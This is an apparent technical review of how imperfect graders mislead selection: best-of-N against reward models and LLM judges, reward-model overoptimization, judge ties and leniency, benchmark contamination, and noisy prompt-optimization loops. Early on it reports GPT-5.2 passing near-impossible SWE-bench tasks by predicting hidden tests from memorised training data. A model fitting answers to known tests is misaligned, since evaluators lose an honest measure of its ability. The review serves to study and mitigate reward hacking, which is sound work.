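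A pass rate of 99% implies an accuracy of 101.5%, which is impossible. Ordinary correct answers pass at a rate of only 1 − f, or 98%, so a higher score means that the model got lucky, the auditors overestimated f, or the model's answers fit the tests better than ordinary correct answers do. On 500 questions, a model that is always correct would score 98% give or take 0.6 points, so 99% would be only mildly surprising, whereas 100% would happen by chance about once in 25,000 attempts. Ordinary wrong answers can't explain the excess, because they pass less often than correct ones.

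In one documented case, GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. The resulting code may be entirely correct, but a model that has memorised what the tests require has an advantage it would not have on a new bug.

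The evidence for SWE-bench Pro is weaker. Excluding tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, the two reviews found that 23% and 25% of tasks had overly strict tests or inadequate descriptions. If nobody could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, at least 4% to 5% of the benchmark. The model could have done so without having seen the answers, because a strict test still accepts some correct solutions, and a model that follows a project's naming habits will sometimes choose the name that the test requires. Some reviewers may also have been too severe. OpenAI had earlier found that contamination was much rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

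### Ties at the top mark

A cap on a finer scale works like a pass mark, because all outputs that reach the cap get the same score. Take the late-stage pool from earlier, with an average quality of 0.94, a quality spread of 0.02 and normal error with a spread of 0.05, and suppose the grader records every score above 1 as exactly 1. About 13% of outputs then get full marks. With enough draws, best-of-N chooses at random among these, so its gain can't exceed 0.012. Without the cap, a thousand draws would gain 0.024.

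The cap does protect against rare, very large errors. In the pool where 90% of answers are right and the grader's error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a cap at 1 keeps the winner's accuracy at 95.8% however many answers the developer draws. Without the cap, the winner's accuracy falls to 90.3% at a million draws.

Language-model judges' scores often cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had judges rate pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred.

 

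The 2025 paper found that Llama 70B, grading on a five-point scale, scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and equal or higher in 92.6%, so it tied on 42.5%. If a coin toss settled the ties, it would choose correctly 71% of the time. InternLM2.5 20B tied on 69% of pairs and would choose correctly only 51% of the time under the same rule.

High marks can come from a lenient grader rather than good work. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tests judges on research-level mathematics. Two Qwen3 judges were so lenient that their marks were heavily concentrated near the cap of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges spread their marks for the same solutions across the scale.

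When ties are common, the rule for breaking them can matter more than the judge's marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert images of tables into web code and then revise each result seven times. A judge marked every version out of 100 without seeing the correct table. On 476 financial tables, it gave equal marks to 49% of the pairs of versions that differed. Choosing the version with the highest mark beat a random choice when ties went to the earliest version, but did worse than random when ties went to the latest. The revisions tended to make these tables worse, so favouring early versions helped regardless of the judge's marks. Even when ties went to the earliest version, the chosen versions were slightly worse on average than the first attempts.

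A finer scale wouldn't have solved the problem. Other judges in Kim's experiment gave tied scores to as few as 6% of pairs, but their rankings were either almost unrelated to true quality or negatively related to it.

### How often judges repeat their marks

Averages over many answers can be stable even when individual marks are not. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B marked 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same mark every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini marked a smaller sample of 200 cases per task ten times. The uncertainty in the averages was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the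 ranking.

Best-of-N depends on individual marks, which are less repeatable. When Kim's judge marked the same output three times, all three marks matched only 68.6% of the time, even at the setting that should make its marks least random. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of conversational questions gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time. Some judges' repeated ratings in that study agreed well on the coherence of summaries but very poorly on their fluency. If the summaries were about equally fluent, restriction of range may explain part of the poor agreement on fluency.

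*Into the Unknown* requires a submission to pass every relevant rubric item. It compared two judges by having each grade 52 research papers written by AI agents four times. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated its rating on 93% to 95% of individual rubric items, compared with 88% to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But it gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7% of the papers, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra, apparently because its rating changes more often affected items that decided the overall grade. Requiring every item to pass penalizes excellent work the most. If a judge wrongly fails each item 2% of the time, independently, a flawless submission fails a 20-item rubric about a third of the time.

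These measurements provide little evidence about strong answers. The best model in the *ListQA* test averaged 0.35 out of 1, and none of the submissions to *Into the Unknown* met all its conditions. GPT-6 Astra agreed with itself perfectly on some of the later decisions, partly because it never passed anything at that stage. Near the ceiling, full marks can also increase this self-agreement, as they did for Gemini in Alexander's experiment.

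*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) did study strong answers, though it compared two judges instead of repeating one judge's marks. It used 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems that a mathematician had checked by hand. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, disagreed with GPT-5 mini on 338 of GPT-5's answers. The two judges still gave GPT-5 nearly the same overall accuracy, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out. For other models they didn't cancel, and the choice of judge changed which model came first.

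Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. In 14, the problem or its reference answer was flawed. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, also made a mistake on a problem that asked for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property. The reference answer listed only four pairs, while GPT-5 gave a more general answer that the mathematicians confirmed was correct and complete. GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the reference answer as correct.

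## Tests with learned graders choosing among sampled answers

Reward models usually have no top score, so the tail of their errors can determine what strong selection achieves. To find out whether best-of-N picks worse answers once N is large enough, researchers need a measure of quality they trust more than the grader. Some use a much larger grader, and others use tasks whose answers a program can check.

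### A larger grader as the measure of quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality, because human judgements are expensive. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used 90% of the labels to train smaller graders with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller grader then picked the answer it scored highest out of N, and the gold model scored those picks.

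As N grew, the small graders' own scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N. The average gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = c₁·d − c₂·d²,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the grader. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger graders had a smaller c₂.

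In the normal model, c₂ would be close to zero, because the best of N normal draws lies about 1.3d standard deviations above the mean, and quality rises in proportion. When c₂ is positive, the gain peaks and then returns to zero at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL divergence. If the peak came at a hundred draws and the formula still held beyond it, the gain would reach zero at about five million draws. Stronger selection would then do worse than a random pick, which independent error can't cause.

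An appendix to the same paper proves the straight-line formula for expected quality, m + r(u − m), in two cases. The formula is exact when quality and error are independent and both normal. It is approximate when quality is normal and the independent error has any shape but stays within a tiny distance δ of its average. As δ shrinks, the formula's inaccuracy becomes negligible even compared with the error variance. This second case suits early development, when quality varies far more than the error. Near the ceiling the error varies more, so the approximation based on the hazard slope applies instead.

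Under either set of conditions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so regressional error of this kind can't explain the fall in the gold scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the grader's score from the start. They attribute the d² term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection picks answers unlike those the grader was trained on. This is a reasonable interpretation of the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

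One weakness of the experiment is that it measures agreement with a larger "gold" grader, so any mistake that both graders make counts as quality. In one sample, the question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a 12-million-parameter grader picked "A sponge", which the gold grader scored at 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold grader scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

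The researchers also compared answers written by two models, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger model's answers were better to start with and improved less with selection. In reinforcement learning, the gap between the grader's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both models. The normal-distribution model predicts a similar result for best-of-N if the grader's errors already outweigh the differences in quality. The winner's average error is κ_N·σ_X²/σ_U. If σ_V is half of σ_X, reducing σ_V to zero raises this error by only 12% but eliminates the real gain. The gold score has no maximum, so neither language model was near a ceiling, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

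Reinforcement learning against the same graders needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given grader score. The two methods' gold scores were much more alike when compared at equal grader scores than at equal KL divergence, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

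### How much better data helps

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this design again, with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters, to study how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons a grader learns from. The earlier paper had found no clean law for this relationship. They trained graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each grader then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and they recorded its gain at the best N.

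This peak gain rose almost linearly with √(log M). A straight line explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the gold grader's labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had reversed a third of them. For the smallest grader, a line in log M fitted about as well, so the exact form of the relationship is uncertain. The gain grew slowly in either case. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

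Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the true gain when quality is normal:

gain ≤ σ_V·√(2·min(D, log(1 + 2pM))).

D is the KL divergence from the original model, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The first part of the limit is that any selection rule with divergence D gains at most D/t + t·σ_V²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing this over t gives σ_V·√(2D). The second part is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal values averages at most σ_V·√(2 log n) above the mean. Once D exceeds what the data can support, drawing more answers mainly turns up the grader's mistakes.

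Both parts are proportional to the spread of quality, so selecting among nearly equal answers gains little, however much training data the grader has. In the late-stage pool, where the quality spread is 0.02, the limit for best-of-sixteen is 0.038, and a perfect grader would gain 0.035. A real grader gains 0.013, and more training data can raise that towards 0.035 but not beyond it.

The gold scores in this experiment were not exactly normally distributed. For all four questions that the researchers examined closely, the scores were skewed to the left, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. A ceiling on quality would also skew the scores to the left, but much more strongly.

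### Measured tails of grader scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, each up to 133 tokens long.

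The Pythia grader's scores on random tokens were close to normal, and so were Starling's scores on Llama's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier might indicate a truly heavy tail, but a standard estimate of tail weight was also consistent with a light one. The results on Llama's texts are the better guide because people don't use graders to choose among random tokens.

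Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also ran a search program that altered sequences to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, while Llama's texts averaged 0.33, but Llama would almost never write that sequence. A model that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Best-of-N would need about 1.7 million draws to move that far. The search therefore found no way to reach enormous scores while staying close to Llama, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

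These measurements are of the score U, which is the sum of the answer's quality V and the grader's error X. Kwa and colleagues say that a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, because quality and error could both have heavy tails that cancel when added, though they consider this unlikely. This can't happen if quality has a minimum. If the worst possible answer has a quality of zero, the error X = U − V can never exceed the score, so large positive errors are at least as rare as large scores. For tasks graded from 0 to 1, a light-tailed score is therefore good evidence that the error's upper tail is also light, at least within the range of scores sampled.

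But the tail of the score doesn't show which answers receive the large errors. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold scores in the 2022 experiment should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the gold scores fell because error depends on quality. Perhaps whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also makes it worse. They also say that OpenAI's graders may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open graders too.

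### Average quality at each rank

Gui and colleagues use a method that doesn't require knowing the distribution of errors. Let q be the fraction of a model's answers that score below a given answer, and let Q(q) be the average quality of answers at that rank. The average quality of the best-of-N winner is then

∫ Q(q)·N·q^(N−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

An answer at rank q wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, which has probability q^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N·q^(N−1). This formula was already known. It implies that two graders with the same average quality at each rank give the same best-of-N results, even if their scores are distributed differently.

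One more draw changes the winner's average quality by

∫ q^N·(1 − q) dQ(q).

The factor q^N·(1 − q) is the chance that the current winner ranks below q and the new answer ranks above q. It is highest at q = N/(N + 1), which is 16/17 when N = 16, so the effect of a seventeenth draw depends mostly on how quality changes around the top 6% of scores. The curve of quality against N can't have more turns than the curve of quality against rank.

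Best-of-N is easy to test because a researcher who has graded and checked 256 answers to each question can calculate the average result for every N up to 256 without sampling more.

### Two mathematics benchmarks

For the first test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored the answers, and a program checked the final results. When the graders' input included the questions, none of the eight combinations of grader and benchmark showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy by N = 256. The largest apparent fall was 0.7 percentage points.

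Gui and colleagues then repeated the scoring without giving the graders the questions. Accuracy clearly fell in one of these eight conditions, the Tulu-3 8B grader on MATH-500, where it peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 points more often than average when this grader was given the question, but 3.1 points less often than average when it wasn't.

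A change in format seems to have contributed to the original result, so missing information was probably not the whole cause. With the question removed, the grader received the answer as if a user had written it. In a control test, the researchers kept the normal format and replaced the question with a note saying that it was omitted. The fall shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When they instead paired each answer with the wrong question, the fall was 1.0 points, also too small to distinguish from chance.

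*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports much larger declines. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers per problem, and an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project chose among them.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

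The two papers got different results on GSM8K even with the same newer grader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, so an old grader can't fully explain the difference between them. In the second paper, accuracy with this grader rose and then fell. In the first, it fell by 0.7 points after its peak, with an interval that included zero. The second paper used twice as many draws and a weaker writer, whose answers probably included more wrong ones for the grader to overrate.

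The required format may also have contributed to the decline. The instructions asked for a number after a row of hash marks, and one wrong answer that the OpenAssistant grader ranked first out of 1,000 was long, carefully explained and not in that format. If the checking program couldn't read some of the selected answers, the decline is partly due to the grader giving higher scores to elaborate answers that ignore instructions. That is still a failure of the grader, but a different one from giving higher scores to bad reasoning.

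### Sixty-five pairs of graders and tasks

The widest test uses public data from PPE, a collection for evaluating reward models. Gui and colleagues took 32 answers to each question from four language models and the scores of 13 reward models on five tasks. The tasks cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. For each of the 65 grader-task pairs, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32.

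The top four were correct more often than average in 59 of the 65 pairs. They were correct less often in the other six, which all involved the Python task, MBPP+. Rank accuracy in the table is how often a grader scores a correct program above a wrong one.

| Grader | Rank accuracy | Top four compared with all 32 | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
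| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |

In the first four rows, selection made results worse from the second draw onwards. These graders ranked worse programs above better ones more often than not, so the problem extended beyond extreme scores. Only Eurus passed the researchers' strict statistical test for accuracy that rises and then falls.

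The second draw is easy to analyse. If a share a of answers is correct, and the grader scores a correct answer above a wrong one with probability A, best-of-two changes accuracy by

a(1 − a)(2A − 1).

At N = 2, the choice affects accuracy only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, which happens with probability 2a(1 − a). Selection therefore lowers accuracy exactly when A is below one half, and all six rows fit this rule.

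Starling 7B's scores on Llama's texts looked almost perfectly light-tailed. Its scores might have a different shape on code, but a tendency to overrate wrong programs is enough to cause the failure, even without a heavy tail. The Nemotron grader also failed, despite having 340 billion parameters.

The wrong programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. They more often had explanatory text around the code, but less often included examples or checks of the result. These correlations don't prove that the graders rewarded any of these features.

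The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four programs beat the average by 13.0 points when Llama 3 8B wrote them but fell 12.7 points below it when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five failing graders also did better than average with some models' programs and worse with others.

### Capping the number of draws

Gui and colleagues used these measurements to cap N. They split the questions for each pair in half. If the top four answers in one half were correct less often than average, they chose the N between 1 and 32 that worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They tested this cap on the other half, then swapped the halves.

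Compared with always using 32 draws, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 pairs, with an interval of 0.19 to 1.68. Essentially all of this benefit came from the six failing pairs, where the cap gained an average of 9.2 points, enough to account for the 0.85-point average over all 65. In four of the six, the gain equals what selection had lost since the first draw, which means the cap turned selection off.

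Ordinary rank accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the measure based on the top four. Of the 130 tests, two for each pair, the cap clearly improved accuracy in nine. When one of these nine was compared with one of the others, the top-four measure gave a higher risk for the test the cap clearly improved 98.3% of the time. Rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. The spread of the top scores, which requires no checked answers, did so only 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

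Rank accuracy worked well because the failing graders were poor over the whole range of scores. The top-four measure would be more useful for a grader that ranks most answers well and fails only near the top, as in the simulations where worse outputs had noisier scores. None of these 65 pairs clearly had that pattern, but nine successes are too few to show that such graders are rare in general.

### Other ways to distrust a high score

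Soft best-of-N picks an answer at random but favours those with higher scores. In the version that Gui and colleagues tested, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e^(γq), where q is its rank and γ sets the strength of selection. The choice is random when γ is zero and nearly always the top-scoring answer when γ is very large. With γ chosen on half of the questions, this method gained 9.2 points in the six failing pairs, the same as the cap. It gained 0.68 points over all 65 pairs, which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points in the other 59.

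Yu and colleagues' pessimistic method lowers the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the grader's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K problems. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of that error from its score. On GSM8K this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. They describe the improvement as monotonic, but their results include a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

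Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the grader did almost as well on GSM8K, with 80.3% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard it did far better than combining typicality with the grader's score, with 22.1% compared with 11.0%. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from reducing the grader's influence. Preferring typical answers is attractive near the ceiling, where most answers are right, but it also limits the gain, because an unusually good answer may look as atypical as a bad one.

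Other proposals make different assumptions. A pessimistic rule by Huang and colleagues (2025) keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the model's own. Yu and colleagues report that sampling more answers didn't make its results worse, but that it seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Gui and colleagues describe two others, Best-of-Tails (Hsu and colleagues, 2026) and HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025).

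| Method | How it limits selection | What it assumes about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on N | Draws fewer answers if checked answers show harm | Errors will be similar on new questions |
| Soft best-of-N | Sometimes passes over the top score | Higher scores are useful overall, but the very highest may mislead |
| Pessimistic scores | Marks down unusual answers | The largest errors fall on unusual answers |
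| Best-of-Tails | Becomes more or less cautious according to the tail of the scores | The shape of the scores shows how far to trust them |
| HedgeTune | Tunes the strength of selection | Quality rises to a single peak and then falls |

The Python results raise doubts about two of these assumptions. The wrong programs with top scores were neat and well formed, so a method that penalises unusual answers might not penalise them. The spread of the scores also did not predict which graders did harm, which is a bad sign for any method that uses only scores. But Best-of-Tails uses a different measure of the tail, and the public data lacked information needed to run it, so neither method has been tested fairly on these programs.

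The cap relies on the weakest assumption, but it requires checked answers from the same writer on the same kind of task. Without them, N = 1 is a low-compute fallback near the ceiling.

### How close these tests come to the ceiling

None of the five papers isolates a writer near its ceiling. The two experiments with gold graders measure quality on a scale without a maximum. Gui and colleagues checked real answers but didn't break down their results by starting accuracy. Yu and colleagues report the highest and final accuracy on each benchmark. The writer lost about a tenth of its peak accuracy on GSM8K, where it was most accurate, a quarter on MATH-500 and nine-tenths on BigBench-Hard. These benchmarks also differ in subject, in answer format and in how well the grader's training covered the material, so something other than the writer's accuracy could explain the order.

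Under the best-of-two formula, a grader that ranks 80% of pairs correctly should raise accuracy by 15 points when starting accuracy is 50%, by 2.9 points when it is 95% and by 0.6 points when it is 99%. A grader that ranks 80% of pairs the wrong way round should lower accuracy by the same amounts. Small samples can easily miss the small effects expected near the ceiling. On MATH-500 with the questions shown, the interval for Tulu's fall ran from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the test could have missed a fall larger than the whole gain available from selection near the ceiling.

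Researchers could study the near-ceiling case with the existing MATH-500 pool, which has 256 checked answers to each problem. They could group the problems by the share of correct answers and plot quality against rank for each group. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time would have about 13 wrong answers, and the top 1% of scores would contain only two or three answers. Researchers would therefore need to average over many such problems to tell whether wrong answers appear in the top 1% too often.

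## Repeated selection on a small evaluation set

Best-of-N chooses once among finished answers. Developers also use scores to choose repeatedly among versions of the instructions or program around a model, in order to improve them. In a keep-if-better loop, a language model proposes a few changes to the current version, called the incumbent. Software scores each changed version on a fixed set of tasks, and the best one replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. The loop then repeats.

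Here V is the share of all tasks of this kind that a version would get right, and U is the share it gets right in the selection set. The error X remains even if an answer key marks every task correctly, because a version can happen to suit the few tasks in the set. The first changes may fix obvious faults and raise V a lot. Later changes differ little from each other or do harm, while the error stays about the same size, so the loop can reach the noise-dominated state within a few rounds.

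### How large the error is

Two versions of an instruction get most of the same tasks right and wrong, and those tasks say nothing about which version is better. Only tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If these are a share q of all tasks, and the versions truly differ in accuracy by Δ, the difference measured on n fresh tasks has variance

(q − Δ²)/n.

Hu and Tang found numerators between about 0.03 and 0.2. With a numerator of 0.1, the standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points for 16 tasks and 2.0 for 256, so a 16-task evaluation is too small to detect a real improvement of two points.

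About half of this variance was specific to each rewrite, and only that half affects the reliability of the choice among rewrites. The rest came from noise in the incumbent's score. Suppose the rewrite-specific part has a standard deviation of 5.6 points with 16 tasks. If the rewrites' true accuracies have a spread of 7 points, the reliability is 61%. If the spread is 0.6 points, the smallest that Hu and Tang measured, the reliability is 1%, and even 256 tasks would raise it to only 16%.

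### What happened when models rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang's main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each rewriting its own instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving math word problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored these on the same 16, 64 or 256 selection items every round. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 items not used for selection.

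In some runs they also scored every rewrite on the 600 items. At least three-quarters of the first rewrites improved on the original sentence on TREC, but at most a quarter did on the other two tasks. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models wrote better first rewrites, but most of their later ones also lowered accuracy.

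With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite in its round was real, and the rest was noise.

The researchers then ran a study with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance and eight runs per condition. After 20 rounds with 16 items, the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on the 600 items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Larger sets also led to better instructions on TREC, where the true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. Larger sets made no detectable difference on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with no detectable change in true accuracy (−0.6 points).

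### Loops that start with little left to gain

Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction it had written in an earlier run. They ran a similar test with GEPA, a prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of instructions, rewrites them in response to mistakes and returns the highest-scoring one. The table gives the gains on the selection items and on the 600 held-out items, in percentage points.

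| System and start | Task | Measured gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
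| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The last row is the closest to a true performance ceiling, because the model already solved 95% of the GSM8K problems. A gain of 6.2 points is about one more correct answer out of sixteen, and more than the five points left to gain. In the other rows, the starting accuracy was between 63% and 70%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but rewriting the instruction had mostly stopped raising accuracy. Noise can therefore dominate a loop well below the task's ceiling.

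A larger selection set makes the reported gain more accurate but leaves fewer evaluations for search. With a budget of 2,250 evaluations from the one-sentence start, GEPA built a pool of 91 programs with 16 selection items and only 9 with 256. The true gains on TREC were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. The extra search with the smaller set made up for the noisier choices, although that set overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

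### When every accepted change is a loss

Hu and Tang derive a limiting case in which all the rewrites are equally good and each is slightly worse than the incumbent. Let the true change be μ, a negative number, and suppose that the loop draws a fresh selection set every round. Each rewrite's measured gain is then μ plus error. Greedy acceptance, which takes the best rewrite whenever its measured gain is positive, accepts one with probability

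p = P(largest error among the rewrites > |μ|).

A change is accepted only if it raises the measured score, so every accepted change appears to be an improvement. But each one lowers true accuracy V by |μ|, so V falls by p·|μ| per round on average.

For example, suppose each round has four rewrites, each two points worse than the incumbent, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts a change in 82% of rounds, and accepted changes appear to gain 4.2 points on average. After ten rounds, the logged gains would total about 35 points, while true accuracy would have fallen by 16. With sixteen times as many selection items, the standard deviation would fall to 1.25 points, and the loop would accept a change in 20% of rounds and lose about four points over ten rounds. Writing sixteen rewrites per round instead of four would increase the loss, because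 with the original standard deviation at least one would almost always look like an improvement.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee that selection with independent error never does worse than a random pick. The winner is as good as a random rewrite, but the rewrites are worse than the incumbent, so the developer would have done better to keep the incumbent.

### Why reusing the same tasks changes this

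Most loops reuse the same selection set. If a version always gives the same answers, its error on that set is stable, and an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score. Later rewrites have to beat that score, so the incumbent's error acts as a hidden acceptance threshold. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in.

In the limiting case, lock-in eventually stops the decline. On a fixed set, U must rise with every accepted change, so if V falls by two points each time, X must rise by more than two. After five accepted changes, the incumbent's error would have to be more than ten points above the starting version's, and ten points is twice the error spread in the example. Each new winner needs a more favorable error than the last, so the loop soon stalls. It stalls later if rewrites resemble the incumbent and so share its favorable error, or if the model sees its mistakes on the selection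 items and adapts to them.

The experiments fit this explanation, though they don't isolate the cause. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first round exceeded their true gains by 9.1 points on average. The fresh-set model predicted 9.0, although its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points. For changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won a round, the excess was 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. These excesses still added up, and by the second half of the runs the incumbent's score was inflated by 13.6 points.

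In a small comparison on TREC with 64 items, drawing fresh items each round produced a worse final instruction than reusing the same items. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes with fresh items, for a true gain of 14.4 points, and 16 changes with reused items, for a true gain of 21.3 points. Three runs are too few to recommend reuse, but the result shows that fresh items don't automatically help a loop that accepts any positive score.

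Random variation in the answers can weaken lock-in. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) ran greedy loops with 40 reused items and small Qwen models whose answers were sampled at random. No large improvement was available, yet the loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K. Between 72% and 100% of these changes failed to raise accuracy on 120 separate problems, and the smallest model ended 4.9 points worse. In Hu and Tang's main study, where the models gave nearly repeatable answers, greedy loops with 16 items accepted fewer than three changes per run on average. The results probably differ because rescoring a randomly sampled model gives it a new error, so an incumbent doesn't keep a score that was high by chance.

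### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A developer who knows how good proposals usually are can calculate when to accept one. Suppose the true changes are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that the measured gain adds an independent normal error with standard deviation e. Shrinking the measured gain towards μ gives the expected true change, and this is positive only if

measured gain > −μ·e²/s².

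If proposals are neutral on average, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is right. If most proposals do harm, the threshold is positive, and it rises steeply as the proposals become more alike. For example, if μ is −7 points, s is 7 points and the per-item variance is 0.1, the threshold is 8.9 points for 16 items and 0.6 for 256. If μ is −1 point and s is 1 point, the threshold for 16 items is 62.5 points, so the loop should effectively stop.

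Hu and Tang estimated μ and s from pilot runs and tested a version of this rule that also allows for the error shared by all rewrites. For single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average, and the Bayes rule did 0.77 points better. This advantage disappeared over whole runs with reused items. With 16 items, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Choosing a rewrite on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy, a difference that chance could explain. A significance test at the 5% level rejected so many real improvements on TREC that it ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy for the two models.

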